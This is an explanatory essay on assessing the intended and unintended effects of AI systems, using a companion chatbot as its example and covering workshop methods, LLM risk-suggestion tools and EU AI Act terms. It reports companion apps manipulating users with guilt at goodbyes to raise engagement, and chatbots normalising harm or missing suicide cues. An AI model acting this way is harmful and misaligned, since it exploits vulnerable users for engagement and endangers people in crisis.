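# Weighing the intended and unintended effects of an AI system before setting guardrails

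## What an impact assessment of an AI system asks

An impact assessment of an AI system is a documented procedure for identifying, estimating and weighing how the system may affect people, and for deciding how to respond. For example, imagine that a small company has built a companion chatbot that offers adults emotional support. It answers at any hour, remembers what a user wrote last week, and costs a monthly subscription. The company advertises it as a companion for bad evenings and doesn't claim that it provides therapy. The software works and the testers like it, but the company still has to decide whether to release it, to whom, and with what protections. To make those decisions, it needs some idea of how the chatbot will affect its users and the people around them.

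AI impact assessment grew out of environmental and privacy impact assessment, in which the planners of a road or a database set out its likely effects before work starts. Early impact assessments dealt with the economic and administrative effects of proposed regulations, according to the Bipartisan Policy Center's explainer *Impact Assessments for Artificial Intelligence*. Governments later applied them to data protection, the environment, health and human rights. In 2018 the AI Now Institute proposed an "algorithmic impact assessment" to help communities judge whether and where an AI system is appropriate.

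### The terms, applied to the chatbot

An effect is a change, good or bad, that the chatbot causes for people, organisations, society or the environment. It is intended if the makers or users aim for it, and unintended if nobody does. Teams measure effects against a baseline, which is what would happen without the system. The chatbot looks much better when a user would otherwise spend the evening in silence than when they would otherwise phone a sister.

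A team can easily misjudge the baseline. Varadarajan, Fishbein and colleagues (2026), in *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden*, surveyed 202 American adults with recent mental health concerns who had used AI for emotional support. Most (71.3%) were in therapy, on psychiatric medication or both. Only 40.1% said they had nobody they trusted to talk to, while 62.4% turned to AI because they did not want to burden or worry another person. A team that assumed its users had nowhere else to go would be wrong about most of this sample, though people with a trusted friend may still not confide in that friend.

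Affected people are everyone the system has an effect on, including those who never open the app, such as the sister who no longer gets the call. The company is the provider, the organisation that supplies the system. A deployer is an organisation that uses it, such as a university that offers the chatbot to its students. The European Union's AI Act uses "provider" and "deployer" in much the same sense. Its definitions, given on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, do not count a person who uses the app privately at home as a deployer.

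The intended purpose is the use for which the provider presents the system, including its setting and users. For this chatbot, it is emotional support at home for adults who feel low or lonely. Misuse is any use outside that purpose, such as a fifteen-year-old signing up with a false date of birth. An effect or a misuse is foreseeable if a reasonable team could have expected it with the knowledge available at the time. The AI Act calls misuse of this kind "reasonably foreseeable misuse". If the company writes "not for emergencies" into its terms of service, messages from people in crisis become misuse, but they remain foreseeable because any team that builds a product for emotional support can expect them. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15% of active ChatGPT users show explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. *Seeking Late Night Life Lines* (Ajmani, Ghosh and colleagues,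 2025) applies that figure to some 800 million weekly users, which gives about 1.2 million people.

A risk is a possible harm together with its likelihood and severity. Severity is how bad the harm is for those who suffer it, including whether anyone can reverse it. A user's death is more severe than an hour of sleep lost to a late conversation, partly because the user cannot recover from it. A guardrail, also called a safeguard or mitigation, is any technical or organisational measure that prevents, limits or repairs a harm. For the chatbot, it could be software that detects crisis messages or a trained person on call. Residual risk is the risk that remains with the guardrails in place, such as the risk to a user whose crisis message the detector misses because it is in slang.

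### Four kinds of effect

An assessment mainly sorts effects by whether the system's makers or users intend them, and by whether they are beneficial or harmful. These distinctions are separate, though people tend to treat intended effects as benefits and unintended ones as harms. *What is consequence scanning?*, a guide by the British charity mySociety to a workshop method for product teams, cautions that intended consequences are not always positive and unintended ones are not always negative. The guide uses the example of a fictional app for reporting bad parking. A driver fined through such an app is harmed by an effect that the council intended.

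Crossing the two distinctions gives a grid of four cells.

| | Beneficial | Harmful |
|---|---|---|
| **Intended** | Users feel less lonely | Frequent use turns into dependence |
| **Unintended** | Users go on to seek professional care | The chatbot gives a bad reply to someone in crisis |

The company sells relief from loneliness, and there is evidence that companion chatbots can provide it. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) cites a study by De Freitas and colleagues in which talking to an AI companion eased loneliness about as much as talking to another person, partly because users felt heard. Longer-term evidence is less favourable. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a platform for chatbots with invented personas, and reached 439 of them again about twelve months later. Users who kept up strong social engagement with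 the chatbots reported lower well-being, mainly because they also spent less time with other people in person. The associations are small, with standardised coefficients between −0.14 and −0.17 for the link from chatbot engagement to time with others. Both of those measures also come from the same follow-up survey, so people whose social lives were already shrinking may have turned to the chatbot. Even so, a chatbot could ease loneliness in the short term and lower well-being over a year, so a team that writes "less lonely" on its list should add a time span.

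Dependence is in the intended row because the makers want people to come back every day. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes an audit of six major companion apps, five of which responded to users' goodbyes with emotional manipulation, such as appeals to guilt, that raised engagement. Some users come to need the companion and turn to it more and more for reassurance, not always happily. One participant in *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026) felt "really sad that I'm venting to an AI" because they had no one else to vent to. It is unclear how common this is. In Varadarajan and colleagues' sample, 21.8% scored at or above the midpoint of a reliance scale. But *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* also describes a 21-day randomised trial in which some of the 183 participants chatted daily with an AI companion and the others played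 word games. Four weeks after the trial, the word games had proved more habit-forming. Three weeks of assigned chatting may not show what happens when people choose a companion and keep it for a year, but the result is evidence against treating every frequent user as an addict.

A critic could fairly object that nobody intended the dependence, only the frequent use, and a careful team may list the two on separate lines. The cell is still useful in practice because this harm comes from the product working as its designers planned, so fixing bugs will not remove it.

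Suppose the first version of the chatbot contains no referrals to doctors or therapists, but some users put a worry into words for the first time and then book an appointment. This benefit is unintended. There is little direct evidence for it. Ajmani and colleagues collected written accounts from 53 people who had turned to a chatbot in a mental health crisis. Many of them went on to take a positive step such as seeking support from peers, though not necessarily professional care. Varadarajan and colleagues looked at professional care specifically and found no detectable link between an AI's suggestion to seek professional or crisis support and contacting a professional (odds ratio 1.09, 95% confidence interval 0.66 to 1.86). The strongest predictor of contacting a professional was already being in therapy. If the makers later add referrals, the effect moves into the intended row because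 they now aim for it.

Most people think first of a bad reply to someone in crisis. Ajmani and colleagues recount a test in which a user mentioned losing a job and asked about tall bridges, and GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, failed to detect the hint of suicide risk and listed some. Users also report subtler failures. In Varadarajan and colleagues' survey, 54.0% of participants had encountered an AI that encouraged or normalised something harmful, discouraged them from talking to other people, or reinforced an ungrounded belief. The share was 44.1% among participants without active suicidal thoughts, 66.7% among those with them, and 90.5% among the 21 who had spent time in a psychiatric hospital in the past year. Only 3.0% of the whole sample said their conversations were harmful or destabilising often or very often. These figures are self-reported, and a person whose false belief a chatbot has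 confirmed would have difficulty noticing.

### Unintended and unforeseen

A doctor who prescribes a strong painkiller knows that it will make some patients drowsy, but she prescribes it anyway because the relief is worth it. The drowsiness is unintended but foreseen, whereas in everyday speech "unintended consequences" usually suggests a surprise. *The Unanticipated Consequences of Technology* distinguishes consequences that nobody foresaw from undesired ones, which people know to be harmful and are willing to accept.

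Responsibility for a harm can depend on whether the company foresaw it. Suppose the company's own tests show that its crisis detector misses one message in fifty, and it releases the chatbot anyway. If a missed message leads to harm, the company cannot call it bad luck, even though it never intended the harm, because it knew the miss rate and chose to release the chatbot. That choice may still have been right if the benefits were large and no better detector existed, but then the assessment should include that argument.

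An effect is foreseeable if the team could have known about it, whether or not anyone did. Suppose nobody at a company considered that widowed users might ask its chatbot to speak as a dead husband. The effect on those users is unforeseen, but if an afternoon of reading about other companion apps would have revealed it, it was also foreseeable, and the team should have listed it. Even a diligent team could not foresee some effects, for reasons that the sociologist Robert K. Merton began to catalogue in 1936.

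### What to write down first

Assessors cannot judge a chatbot's effects without knowing how it will be used. The same software can comfort a pensioner at home or stand in for a counsellor at a prison, and these uses affect different people and carry different stakes. Bogucka, Constantinides and colleagues (2025), in *Impact Assessment Card*, therefore describe a specific use of a system in five components. They read the AI Act as requiring documentation of each use, rather than of a dataset or a model.

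| Component | What the team records | Entry for the companion chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | The goal of the use | Emotional support for adults who feel low or lonely |
| Capability | What the technology does to reach that goal | Open-ended conversation, with a memory of earlier ones |
| Domain | The sector or area of use | Consumer well-being |
| Deployer | Who puts the system to use | The company itself, through its own app |
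| Subject | The people whom the use affects | Subscribers, and the relatives and friends they write about |

A change in one row can alter the whole assessment. If a university counselling service offers the chatbot to students on its waiting list, the purpose and the capability stay the same, but the subjects are now people who have asked for a therapist, and one possible harm is that they give up their place in the queue. *Developing an Ontology for AI Act Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments* (2025) distinguishes the intended purpose, which explains why anyone needs the system, from the intended use, which is that purpose applied in a particular setting.

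The capability row is more useful when it lists specific behaviours. "Conversation" covers a chatbot that promises confidentiality, acts like a human therapist or urges the user to keep talking, and those three behaviours had the strongest links with reliance in Varadarajan and colleagues' survey.

Teams also easily confuse an AI system's subjects with its users. *AI Risk Ontologies for the EU AI Act Compliance* (Golpayegani, Pandit and colleagues, 2026) defines a user as someone who interacts with the system and a subject as anyone subject to it or affected by it. In its made-up example of an exam-monitoring tool, the instructors who receive the alarms are users, and the students whose faces the software analyses are subjects. A companion chatbot's user is also its main subject, so teams can easily forget other subjects, such as an ex-partner whose private life is now in the chatbot's memory.

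### Why accuracy tests and company risk reviews are not enough

The company has already tested its model's performance, which the AI Act defines as "the ability of an AI system to achieve its intended purpose". A chatbot with warm, fluent replies and a perfect memory could pass every such test and still leave some users dependent on it. Bogucka and colleagues cite a review of more than 300 AI auditing tools, which found far less attention to discovering and communicating harms than to technical performance. Even safety tests tend to assess only a model's output. Ajmani and colleagues note that most evaluations for mental health crises feed a model synthetic prompts and grade its replies, without following what happens to a person afterwards. According to Varadarajan and colleagues, no clinically grounded evaluation of general-purpose chatbots has yet been shown to predict outcomes for real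 users at high risk.

The company will probably also have a risk register, which lists risks to the company itself, such as lawsuits, bad press and lost subscribers. Golpayegani and colleagues trace the difference between risks to an organisation and harm to people to the definitions. ISO 31073, the international vocabulary of risk management, defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives", with an organisation's objectives in mind, whereas the AI Act is concerned with harm to people's health, safety and fundamental rights. In their own scheme, a "consequence" affects objectives and an "impact" affects individuals, groups, society or the environment. The two often coincide, as when a user's death devastates a family and leads to a lawsuit against the company. But a dispute over the app's trademark could ruin the company without harming any user, and a user who cannot stop using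 the app could be harmed while the company counts them as a loyal customer.

A risk assessment looks for threats, while an impact assessment also weighs benefits, according to the Bipartisan Policy Center. If a review of the chatbot counts only harms, it will always favour keeping the product off the market, because an unused app can't hurt anyone. If the review also counts benefits, withholding the chatbot is no longer automatically the cautious choice, because people who would otherwise spend the evening in silence lose out.

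### The procedure

The makers of the chatbot would start by listing the effects it might have on everyone it touches and sorting them into intended and unintended, beneficial and harmful. They then estimate how likely each effect is, how large or severe it would be compared with the baseline, and how many people it would affect. They weigh the benefits against the harms and check whether the same people receive both. For each risk that they will not accept as it stands, they choose a guardrail, and if the residual risk is still too high, they change the product or do not release it. After release, they monitor what happens to users and revise the assessment, because their original estimates were partly guesses. ISO (2025), the international standards body, recommends in its standard ISO/IEC 42005 that organisations repeat the assessment throughout a system's life, from design to monitoring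 after release.

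## How teams list the possible effects

The makers of the companion chatbot first need a good list of its possible effects, because they won't estimate or set a guardrail for an effect that nobody has written down. Zhou, Bogucka and Quercia (2026) note in *Small-world Networks of Agents Brainstorm AI Risks* that people who start from a blank page tend to focus on familiar risks such as privacy and security, and to overlook harms that are indirect or that fall on one particular group. Workshop methods prompt a team to consider other people and later events.

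### Consequence scanning

The British think tank Doteveryone designed consequence scanning as a short meeting that fits into a software team's ordinary planning. "Consequence" here means the same as "effect". In Doteveryone's *Consequence Scanning*, the team answers three questions about a product or feature:

1. What are its intended and unintended consequences?
2. Which positive consequences do we want to focus on?
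3. Which consequences do we want to mitigate?

Digital Catapult's *Avoiding unintended consequences through an agile approach* (2019) recommends inviting people from security, customer service, marketing and policy as well as the core team. A small startup can ask friends and peers. *Consequence scanning when you work with technology*, from the British charity body NCVO, adds people who represent the community the product is for. For the chatbot, that would include some adults who feel low or lonely.

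The meeting follows Doteveryone's *Consequence Scanning Recommended Structure*. Someone explains the meeting's purpose and pins up the effects the company intends, such as "users feel less lonely". Everyone then writes down further effects in silence, drawing on their own expertise and experience. They post their notes, group similar ones, and write in silence again with everyone's notes in view. Writing in silence helps because in open discussion people have to wait for others to finish speaking, and some hold back for fear of criticism. *When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment* (Govers, Šćepanović and Quercia, 2026) lists these as the usual weaknesses of free-form brainstorming.

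Participants also get prompts. Doteveryone's *Unintended Consequences of Digital Technology* (2020) groups unintended consequences into six categories, with common causes under each. The chatbot's makers might fill them in like this:

| Doteveryone's category | A possible effect of the chatbot |
|---|---|
| Imbalance in the benefits of technology | Replies are less helpful to people who write in a second language |
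| Unforeseen uses | A jealous partner reads a user's old conversations |
| Erosion of trust | An update changes the chatbot's manner, and regular users feel deserted |
| Impact on the environment | Long nightly conversations use electricity in a data centre |
| Changes in norms and behaviours | Users start to expect friends to reply at once |
| Displacement and societal shifts | Employers drop staff counselling because the app is cheaper |

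The software company Salesforce also offers prompts, such as "What could this mean for well being and relationships?", in its *Incorporate Ethics by Design Concepts*. NCVO's prompts include whether the business model could fuel addiction and whether a product could affect children or older people differently. A company that sells a monthly subscription has good reason to use the addiction prompt, because the question is an awkward one for its business.

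In the second half of the meeting, the team sorts its notes by how much control it has over each consequence. Salesforce's *Plan a Consequence Scanning Workshop* defines three categories. "Act" covers consequences within the participants' control, "influence" covers those they can affect but not decide, and "monitor" covers those beyond their control that they still need to understand. Participants then vote with sticky dots on which consequences to encourage and which to mitigate, discuss what to do, and assign responsibilities. The team records the results in a log and carries them into its normal planning.

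| Effect | Who it falls on | Category | Next step | Owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The chatbot pleads with users who say goodbye | Users who find it hard to stop | Act | Rewrite the replies to goodbyes | Lead designer |
| Fifteen-year-olds sign up with a false date of birth | Children and their parents | Influence | Ask the app stores about age checks | Founder |
| Employers drop staff counselling | Employees who need a counsellor | Monitor | Follow news from employers | Support manager |

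The second column, which records whom a consequence affects, is an addition to the suggested log. A software tester who tried the method at a meetup reported in QA Hiccupps' *Result!* that the log had no such entry. Without one, a team could easily record "less phoning" as a neutral change in habits and forget the sister who no longer gets the call.

How much control a team has over an effect has little to do with how serious the effect is, so sorting by control can be misleading. Salesforce's example of "influence" is taking a concern to the company's leadership. A product team could put user dependence in that category, since only the founders can change a business model that profits from users who never leave. The most serious harm the team listed might then get the vaguest next step. Dot voting has a similar problem because it measures how many participants are worried about an effect,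 and an effect on people outside the room may get no dots.

In *Consequence scanning* (2023), designers on the British government's GOV.UK Forms team describe a session they held shortly before opening their form-building tool to more users. They spent an hour on questions such as who might not benefit and who would be accountable when something went wrong. They then sorted the themes into problems to solve now, next or later, and turned them into action tickets. They found the hour too full of activities to leave much time for discussion. They also found the method less useful for new and undefined ideas, although Doteveryone recommends running it from a product's initial conception. A team can still use the method early if it picks something specific to discuss. For example, "the chatbot remembers what users tell it about other people" is a better subject than "the chatbot", and the designers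 can discuss it before they have built it and grown attached to it.

The GOV.UK account is useful on how to run a session, but it comes from one team and includes no comparison, so we can't tell whether the team found more effects than it would have in an ordinary meeting.

### The Futures Wheel

Consequence scanning produces a flat list of effects. In a Futures Wheel, participants follow each effect to further effects. Govers and colleagues ran one on a companion chatbot. They put "Chatbot companions will become mainstream" in the centre of a canvas, and the participants answered the question "If this trend occurs, what happens next?" Their answers formed the first ring. The participants then asked the same question about each answer to form a second ring, and repeated the step for a third. They waited until the wheel was complete to colour-code each effect as positive, negative or neutral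 and propose mitigations for the negative ones.

If companion chatbots become mainstream, people who feel low at night might open an app instead of phoning a friend (first ring). Friends would then hear less about each other's troubles (second ring), and fewer people would notice when a friend is becoming seriously ill (third ring). The same starting point could also lead to a better outcome. Someone's tired sister might get fewer midnight calls from them, so she has more patience at the weekend and they get on better.

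The further out an effect lies, the more steps have to happen to produce it. Suppose each step in the first chain has a 60% chance of happening, given that the earlier ones have happened. The first-ring effect then has a 60% chance, the second-ring effect 36% and the third-ring effect about 22%. A longer chain can feel more convincing because each step makes sense of the one before, even though every extra step makes the whole chain less likely.

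Participants add a first-order effect only if everyone agrees it is plausible. This rule keeps irrelevant ideas off the wheel, but it gives each participant a veto. If only one participant has ever been dependent on a companion app, the others may reject the effect that person knows best. A team could keep a separate list of rejected effects and show it to users later.

The outer rings need more time than the first. Policy Horizons Canada (2018), a Canadian government foresight body, publishes an 85-minute agenda for a similar exercise, the cascade diagram. The agenda gives ten minutes to first-order consequences and thirty to the second, third and fourth orders. Another fifteen minutes go to making sure everyone understands the change they are discussing.

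### Empathy mapping

Empathy mapping looks at one person at a time, whereas a Futures Wheel soon moves on to society as a whole. In Govers and colleagues' version, a team picks or invents two people with a stake in the system, one it finds easy to relate to and one it finds hardest to relate to. For each person, the team writes down what they see, say, do, hear, think and feel, in that order. It then colour-codes the entries as positive, negative or neutral, adds related benefits and risks, and proposes mitigations.

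The chatbot's makers are mostly in their twenties and thirties, so their second person might be a retired bus driver who lives alone.

| Heading | Entry for the retired bus driver |
|---|---|
| Sees | Advertisements for the app between television programmes |
| Says | "It's only a bit of company" |
| Does | Talks to the chatbot from dinner until bedtime |
| Hears | His daughter asking why he never rings |
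| Thinks | It remembers more about my week than she does |
| Feels | Calmer at night, embarrassed in the morning |

The entries under "does" and "hears" suggest that the chatbot is replacing calls to his daughter. "Thinks" adds a possible reason: the memory feature makes the chatbot seem more attentive than his family. The company could test changes to that feature, but its developers would hardly know what to test if they had only a line such as "social isolation".

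The bus driver is made up, and the people guessing his thoughts chose him because they found him hard to understand. The danger is that a team can fill the map with stereotypes and feel that it has consulted older users. Showing the finished map to a few retired people who live alone would be an easy way to check it.

### Language models that suggest effects

Since about 2023, researchers have built tools that use language models to suggest effects. The early ones mostly served a single developer. *RiskLens* (2026) describes several of them. AHA! generated examples of harm to particular groups in a given deployment scenario. ExploreGen proposed possible uses of a technology and classified each by the risk categories of the EU's AI Act. Farsight worked inside the software developers use to try out prompts. It compared a developer's prompt with incident reports by "embedding similarity", which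 means it turned each text into a list of numbers and looked for reports whose numbers were close to the prompt's. It also generated use cases, affected people and harms, which the developer could edit. RiskRAG, from 2025, generated draft risks for a model. Govers and colleagues reviewed eight studies of such tools and found that every tool assisted individuals and none was built for teams to deliberate with.

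According to Zhou and colleagues, a model acting as a single expert also tends to produce risks that are plausible and severe but generic. Teams can address this by drawing on documented cases. *RiskLens* ranks past incidents for a new product by the product's technical, operational and user-facing attributes. *LITMUS* (2026) draws on scientific literature instead. It splits a use of AI into single intents, pairs each intent with a risk from a taxonomy, retrieves passages that deal with both, and classifies each passage as supporting the risk or not. For the chatbot, one pair might be "comfort a user" and "emotional dependence", which researchers have written about a good deal.

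*LITMUS* agreed well with human experts and with a public database of AI incidents. It worked better on well-documented kinds of risk than on sparsely documented ones, as is likely for any method that relies on past evidence. A team can use such a tool to catch harms that the team should have known about. If the tool finds nothing for a new feature, that may only mean that nobody has studied the feature yet.

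### From kinds of bias to harms

An effect is easier to prevent if the team knows where it comes from. Tantalaki, Vei and Vakali (2026), in *ECHO*, start from biases that enter a system during its development and look for the harms that people associate with each. They use five kinds of bias:

- **Representation bias:** the data leave out or underrepresent some groups.
- **Measurement bias:** the data use a poor stand-in for what the team wants to know, such as time spent in the app for well-being.
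- **Algorithmic bias:** choices in the model's design produce more errors for some groups than for others.
- **Evaluation bias:** the tests do not resemble the system's real users, or use the wrong measure of success.
- **Deployment bias:** an organisation uses the system in a setting for which nobody designed it.

ECHO first identifies who has a stake in the system, including "passive" stakeholders, who may be badly affected but have no part in building or running it. It then turns each abstract bias into a vignette, a short invented scenario about a particular role in a particular domain. Human participants and a language model read the vignettes and judge which harms could follow, choosing from an existing taxonomy of harm. The answers go into an ethical matrix, a table with people in the rows, biases in the columns and harms in the cells. A small one for the chatbot, in the version where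 a university offers it to students, could look like this:

| | Evaluation bias: the team tested the crisis detector only on standard English | Deployment bias: the university uses the chatbot in place of counsellors |
|---|---|---|
| **Student** | A crisis message in slang gets a cheerful reply | The student loses access to a human counsellor |
| **Student's parents** | They learn of the crisis too late | They have nobody at the university to call |

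The columns point to different remedies. The company can repair its tests, but the university decides whether to keep its counsellors.

Tantalaki and colleagues applied ECHO to disease diagnosis and to hiring, and the harms that participants linked to a bias varied with the context. A developer therefore can't copy the harms of "representation bias" from a general table. The links are also based on participants' judgments and a language model's outputs about which harms are plausible, not on what has happened to patients or job applicants.

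Because ECHO's list starts from biases, it could also miss one of the main harms of a companion chatbot. Users can become dependent on a chatbot even if it treats every group equally well and the company has tested it properly. ECHO is better suited to systems that sort people, such as hiring software, than to products that can harm people partly because they are appealing.

### An experiment on AI help in workshops

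Govers and colleagues tested whether AI help improves the lists that teams produce. They first held five design workshops with 28 people to find out what help teams wanted. An early version of their tool posted its own idea every five to seven minutes. Participants found this intrusive, and one called it "patronising". The final version responded only when asked. It could give a short hint, suggest or refine an item, group similar notes, or search for real incidents related to a risk. It ran on GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from April 2025.

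The evaluation involved ten further workshops with 54 people, who played developers at the company behind the product. Six teams assessed a companion chatbot for emotional support. Two used the Futures Wheel, two used empathy mapping and two brainstormed freely, and one team in each pair had AI help. The other four teams assessed a system that monitors kidney patients and allocates transplants. Two of these used the Futures Wheel and two used empathy mapping, again with AI help for one team in each pair. Each combination of product, method and AI help therefore had only one team.

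The teams listed benefits, risks and mitigations. The counts below are theirs, and the last row divides the total by the number of participants.

| | Chatbot, with AI | Chatbot, without AI | Kidney system, with AI | Kidney system, without AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benefits | 68 | 29 | 33 | 27 |
| Risks | 96 | 80 | 46 | 42 |
| Mitigations | 78 | 54 | 59 | 29 |
| Total | 242 | 163 | 138 | 98 |
| Participants | 15 | 14 | 14 | 11 |
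| Items per participant | 16.1 | 11.6 | 9.9 | 8.9 |

For the chatbot, the total is 48% higher with AI help, as Govers and colleagues report. For the kidney system, they report a 22% increase, but their own counts give 41%. The 22% is probably a mistake, since it matches the increase in benefits alone (33 against 27). Even the 41% is a poor measure of what the AI contributed, because the teams with AI help had 14 members in total and the others had 11. Per participant, the increase is about 11% for the kidney system and 39% for the chatbot. These figures are also rough, since an extra team member may mostly repeat what others have said.

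The extra items were unevenly spread across categories. For the chatbot, teams with AI help listed more than twice as many benefits but only 20% more risks. For the kidney system, they listed about twice as many mitigations and 10% more risks. A team that wants AI help mainly to find overlooked harms should not expect its list of harms to grow by anywhere near 48%.

To judge quality, Govers and colleagues recruited 90 people through the online platform Prolific who worked in law or AI engineering and used AI at least three times a week. Five of them rated each item. Teams with AI help wrote more items, and for the chatbot, their items also scored higher on most measures. On a five-point scale, the plausibility of risks averaged 3.86 with AI help and 3.56 without, and their severity averaged 3.56 and 3.30. The largest gap was in the plausibility of mitigations, at 3.94 and 3.31. Uniqueness,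 meaning how specific an item is to this use of AI, did not detectably differ. Novelty was slightly higher with AI help for benefits (2.02 against 1.90 on a three-point scale) but not detectably higher for risks or mitigations.

AI help brought few gains on the kidney system. Teams with AI help listed more specific risks (1.96 against 1.75 out of three), and their mitigations looked somewhat more effective (3.85 against 3.68 out of five), but the benefits they listed were less specific (1.90 against 2.09). Govers and colleagues conclude that AI amplifies the expertise a team already has. This fits their participant data, since none of the 14 people on the AI-assisted kidney teams worked or studied in health or life sciences. A newer model might offer better suggestions about transplants, but a team without a clinician would still have trouble telling which ones were right.

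The ratings have limits even for the chatbot. A lawyer or an engineer can say whether a harm sounds plausible, but that doesn't show whether it happens to users. Items from the same team are also likely to resemble each other, and the statistical model used method and AI help as predictors but left out team. With three teams on each side, one unusually good team could account for much of the difference, and the significance tests probably make the result look firmer than it is.

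Govers and colleagues left free-form brainstorming out of the kidney workshops because, they write, the structured methods had shown a clear advantage on the chatbot. Their risk ratings support this for empathy mapping, whose risks averaged 4.03 for plausibility, against 3.72 for free-form brainstorming. Futures Wheel risks were rated no more plausible than free-form ones, averaging 3.69 in the first ring, 3.55 in the second and 3.32 in the third. Their severity ratings barely changed between rings, ranging from 3.40 to 3.46. Raters therefore considered the distant harms less plausible but about as severe, so a team that drops the outer ring to save time would lose effects that could matter as much as the others if they occurred.

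For the kidney system, the risks that teams identified through empathy mapping scored lower for severity than the first-ring risks from the Futures Wheel (3.30 against 3.95). One possible reason is that few people know what a transplant patient sees and hears, whereas most can imagine a lonely person with a phone. There were too few teams to say which method is best.

### Calmer participants

Govers and colleagues also asked participants, before and after the workshop, how they would feel if they were responsible for assessing, designing or developing the chatbot. On five-point scales, adjusted for their earlier answers, participants with AI help reported less anxiety than those without it (1.77 against 2.47), more control (2.89 against 2.04) and more confidence in carrying out an assessment (3.80 against 3.03). They were also more comfortable using the chatbot or recommending it to a close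 friend (2.74 against 1.97). The kidney teams showed no significant differences.

Govers and colleagues count these changes as improvements. In some ways they may be, since an anxious developer might avoid the subject, and a team that has found workable mitigations has a reason to feel calmer. But both groups had read the same description of the same chatbot. The people with AI help were more willing to recommend it, even though it was no safer and their teams had listed more risks. Their longer lists of benefits may have contributed, and so may the mitigations the tool kept suggesting, none of which anyone had built or tested.

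Reassurance would be harmless if the participants' judgement had improved with it, but the experiment did not test that. A test would have had to compare their confidence with evidence from outside the workshop, such as the harms that real users of companion chatbots report. One participant gave a hint that judgement may have worsened, observing that members became "less critical of what the tool said" when teams used it under time pressure. The chatbot's makers therefore can't treat a team's calm at the end of a workshop as evidence that the list is complete.

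Participants preferred to develop their own ideas first and turned to the AI tool when they got stuck or were short of time, which suggests a sensible order of work. They liked having it group their notes, and they valued the real incidents, such as romance fraud involving relationship chatbots. Fewer than a quarter of the final ideas came directly from the AI.

### Indirect and long-term effects

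Govers and colleagues noticed that people wrote more systemic and longer-term risks than the AI did. The AI's risks mostly concerned what the model could or could not do. This difference is important for a companion chatbot because a risk like "friends stop telling each other their troubles" could follow from thousands of good replies, unlike "gives wrong medical advice", which is a fault in a reply.

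The observation comes from reading the items for themes, not from counting them, and the instructions to the model may partly explain it. The prompt for a new risk required a specific, actionable risk in under ten words, and its example of a good answer was a system that misjudges résumés with non-English names. A model that follows such a prompt will tend to describe faults in software rather than slow changes in how people treat each other, which are hard to fit into ten words and which developers can't act on quickly.

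Zhou and colleagues used language models in another way. They began with five roles, such as developer, end user and regulator. A model playing each role named others whom the chatbot would affect or who could influence it. The model then played those roles to name more, and the program merged near-duplicates. It then linked the roles into a "small-world" network, which has tight clusters with a few connections between them. For each role, the model received the risks already listed for the role's immediate predecessors in the network and added new ones. Finally, the program ranked the risks by the network position of the roles that raised them. One ranking favoured roles with high betweenness, which often lie on the shortest path between two others. A parent, for instance, may connect the home with the school.

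The ranking by betweenness scored about 1.1 points higher for novelty than a single model working alone, on a five-point scale. But the raters had scored only risks written by human practitioners, and the comparison used the scores of those that matched a machine-made risk. A machine-made risk that no practitioner had thought of therefore had no score, although such risks would be the most interesting. The simulated parent received the top novelty score for unhealthy over-reliance on the chatbot, a harm that earlier research had documented, as Zhou and colleagues acknowledge.

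In their second, more informative experiment, they gave the Futures Wheel to 40 young chatbot users, mostly from non-Western backgrounds, in eleven teams. Six teams first read a list of risks from the network, and five read an equally long list from AI practitioners. Both groups averaged 5.2 risks per team in the first ring. The teams with the network's list averaged 8.7 in the second ring and 7.2 in the third, while the others averaged 5.2 in each. In total, the teams with the network's list found 21.1 risks per team, against 15.6 for the others. They also named more than twice as many socioeconomic and environmental risks (5.6 against 2.4).

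AI can therefore help people think about indirect effects if it gives them a varied starting point and lets them find further effects themselves. Zhou and colleagues counted and categorised the extra effects but did not have them rated, so their quality is unknown. Some may be far-fetched, since raters in the experiment by Govers and colleagues found risks in the outer rings less plausible. Zhou and colleagues also had no group that started from a blank page, as many teams do.

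Zhou and colleagues recommend using the network to prepare for a workshop and warn against using it as a replacement. In their comparison, only 108 (44%) of the 244 risks that the AI practitioners had written for a companion chatbot matched any risk from the systems the researchers tried, so a company that relied on those systems alone would have missed the other 136.

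## How the effects are sorted

After the workshops, the makers of the companion chatbot have a long, unsorted list of possible effects. They can't weigh these effects yet, partly because people use the same word for different problems. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024), which collects 1,725 risks from 74 published documents, gives the example of "privacy", which can mean that a model doesn't leak sensitive training data or that people are free from government surveillance. On the chatbot's list, it might mean that the chatbot repeats one user's confession to another, or that a husband reads his wife's conversations on her phone. Repairing the memory feature would fix the first problem but not the second, which needs a PIN on the app.

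To judge what kind of guardrail could work, a team needs to know how each effect comes about, how soon it appears, whether anyone can undo it, and who bears it. Sorting the effects by intention and by benefit or harm doesn't provide this information.

### Intended purpose and misuse

Under the EU's AI Act, a system's intended purpose is the use that its provider has in mind for it, along with the setting and conditions of that use. In the text on the European Commission's site, the purpose depends on the provider's instructions and technical documentation, and also on its advertising and sales statements. The provider therefore can't settle the purpose in its terms of service alone. If it writes "not for emergencies" in the terms but promises "someone to talk to when you can't go on" on a poster, a regulator could reasonably treat crisis messages as part of the intended purpose, and the warning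 in the terms would then be a poor defence.

The Act defines reasonably foreseeable misuse as use outside the intended purpose that could arise from the way people can be expected to behave, or from contact between the system and other software, AI or not. Such misuse need not be malicious or even harmful. For example, someone who practises English with the companion chatbot is using it outside its intended purpose, but may benefit from doing so.

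The final draft of ISO/IEC 42005, *AI system impact assessment* (2025), defines foreseeable misuse more narrowly than the AI Act does, limiting it to the "readily predictable behaviour of intended users". According to a note, this includes all types of users, such as children and elderly people. But a fifteen-year-old is not an intended user of an app for adults, and neither is a husband who picks up his wife's phone. A team that read the definition strictly could leave both off its list, so the AI Act's wording is safer to sort by.

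The team should also record who commits each misuse, because most guardrails work only on particular people. An age check may stop the fifteen-year-old, but it won't affect an employer who buys the app for staff and closes the counselling service. A clause in the employer's contract might prevent that. Misuse can also change who holds legal duties. Under the AI Act, anyone who changes a system's intended purpose so that it becomes "high-risk", a category with stricter rules, takes on the duties of a provider. CEE Legal Matters' *How AI's Intended Purpose Could Define Companies' EU Regulatory Burden* gives the example of a company whose staff use Microsoft's Copilot assistant to screen CVs after Microsoft has forbidden it.

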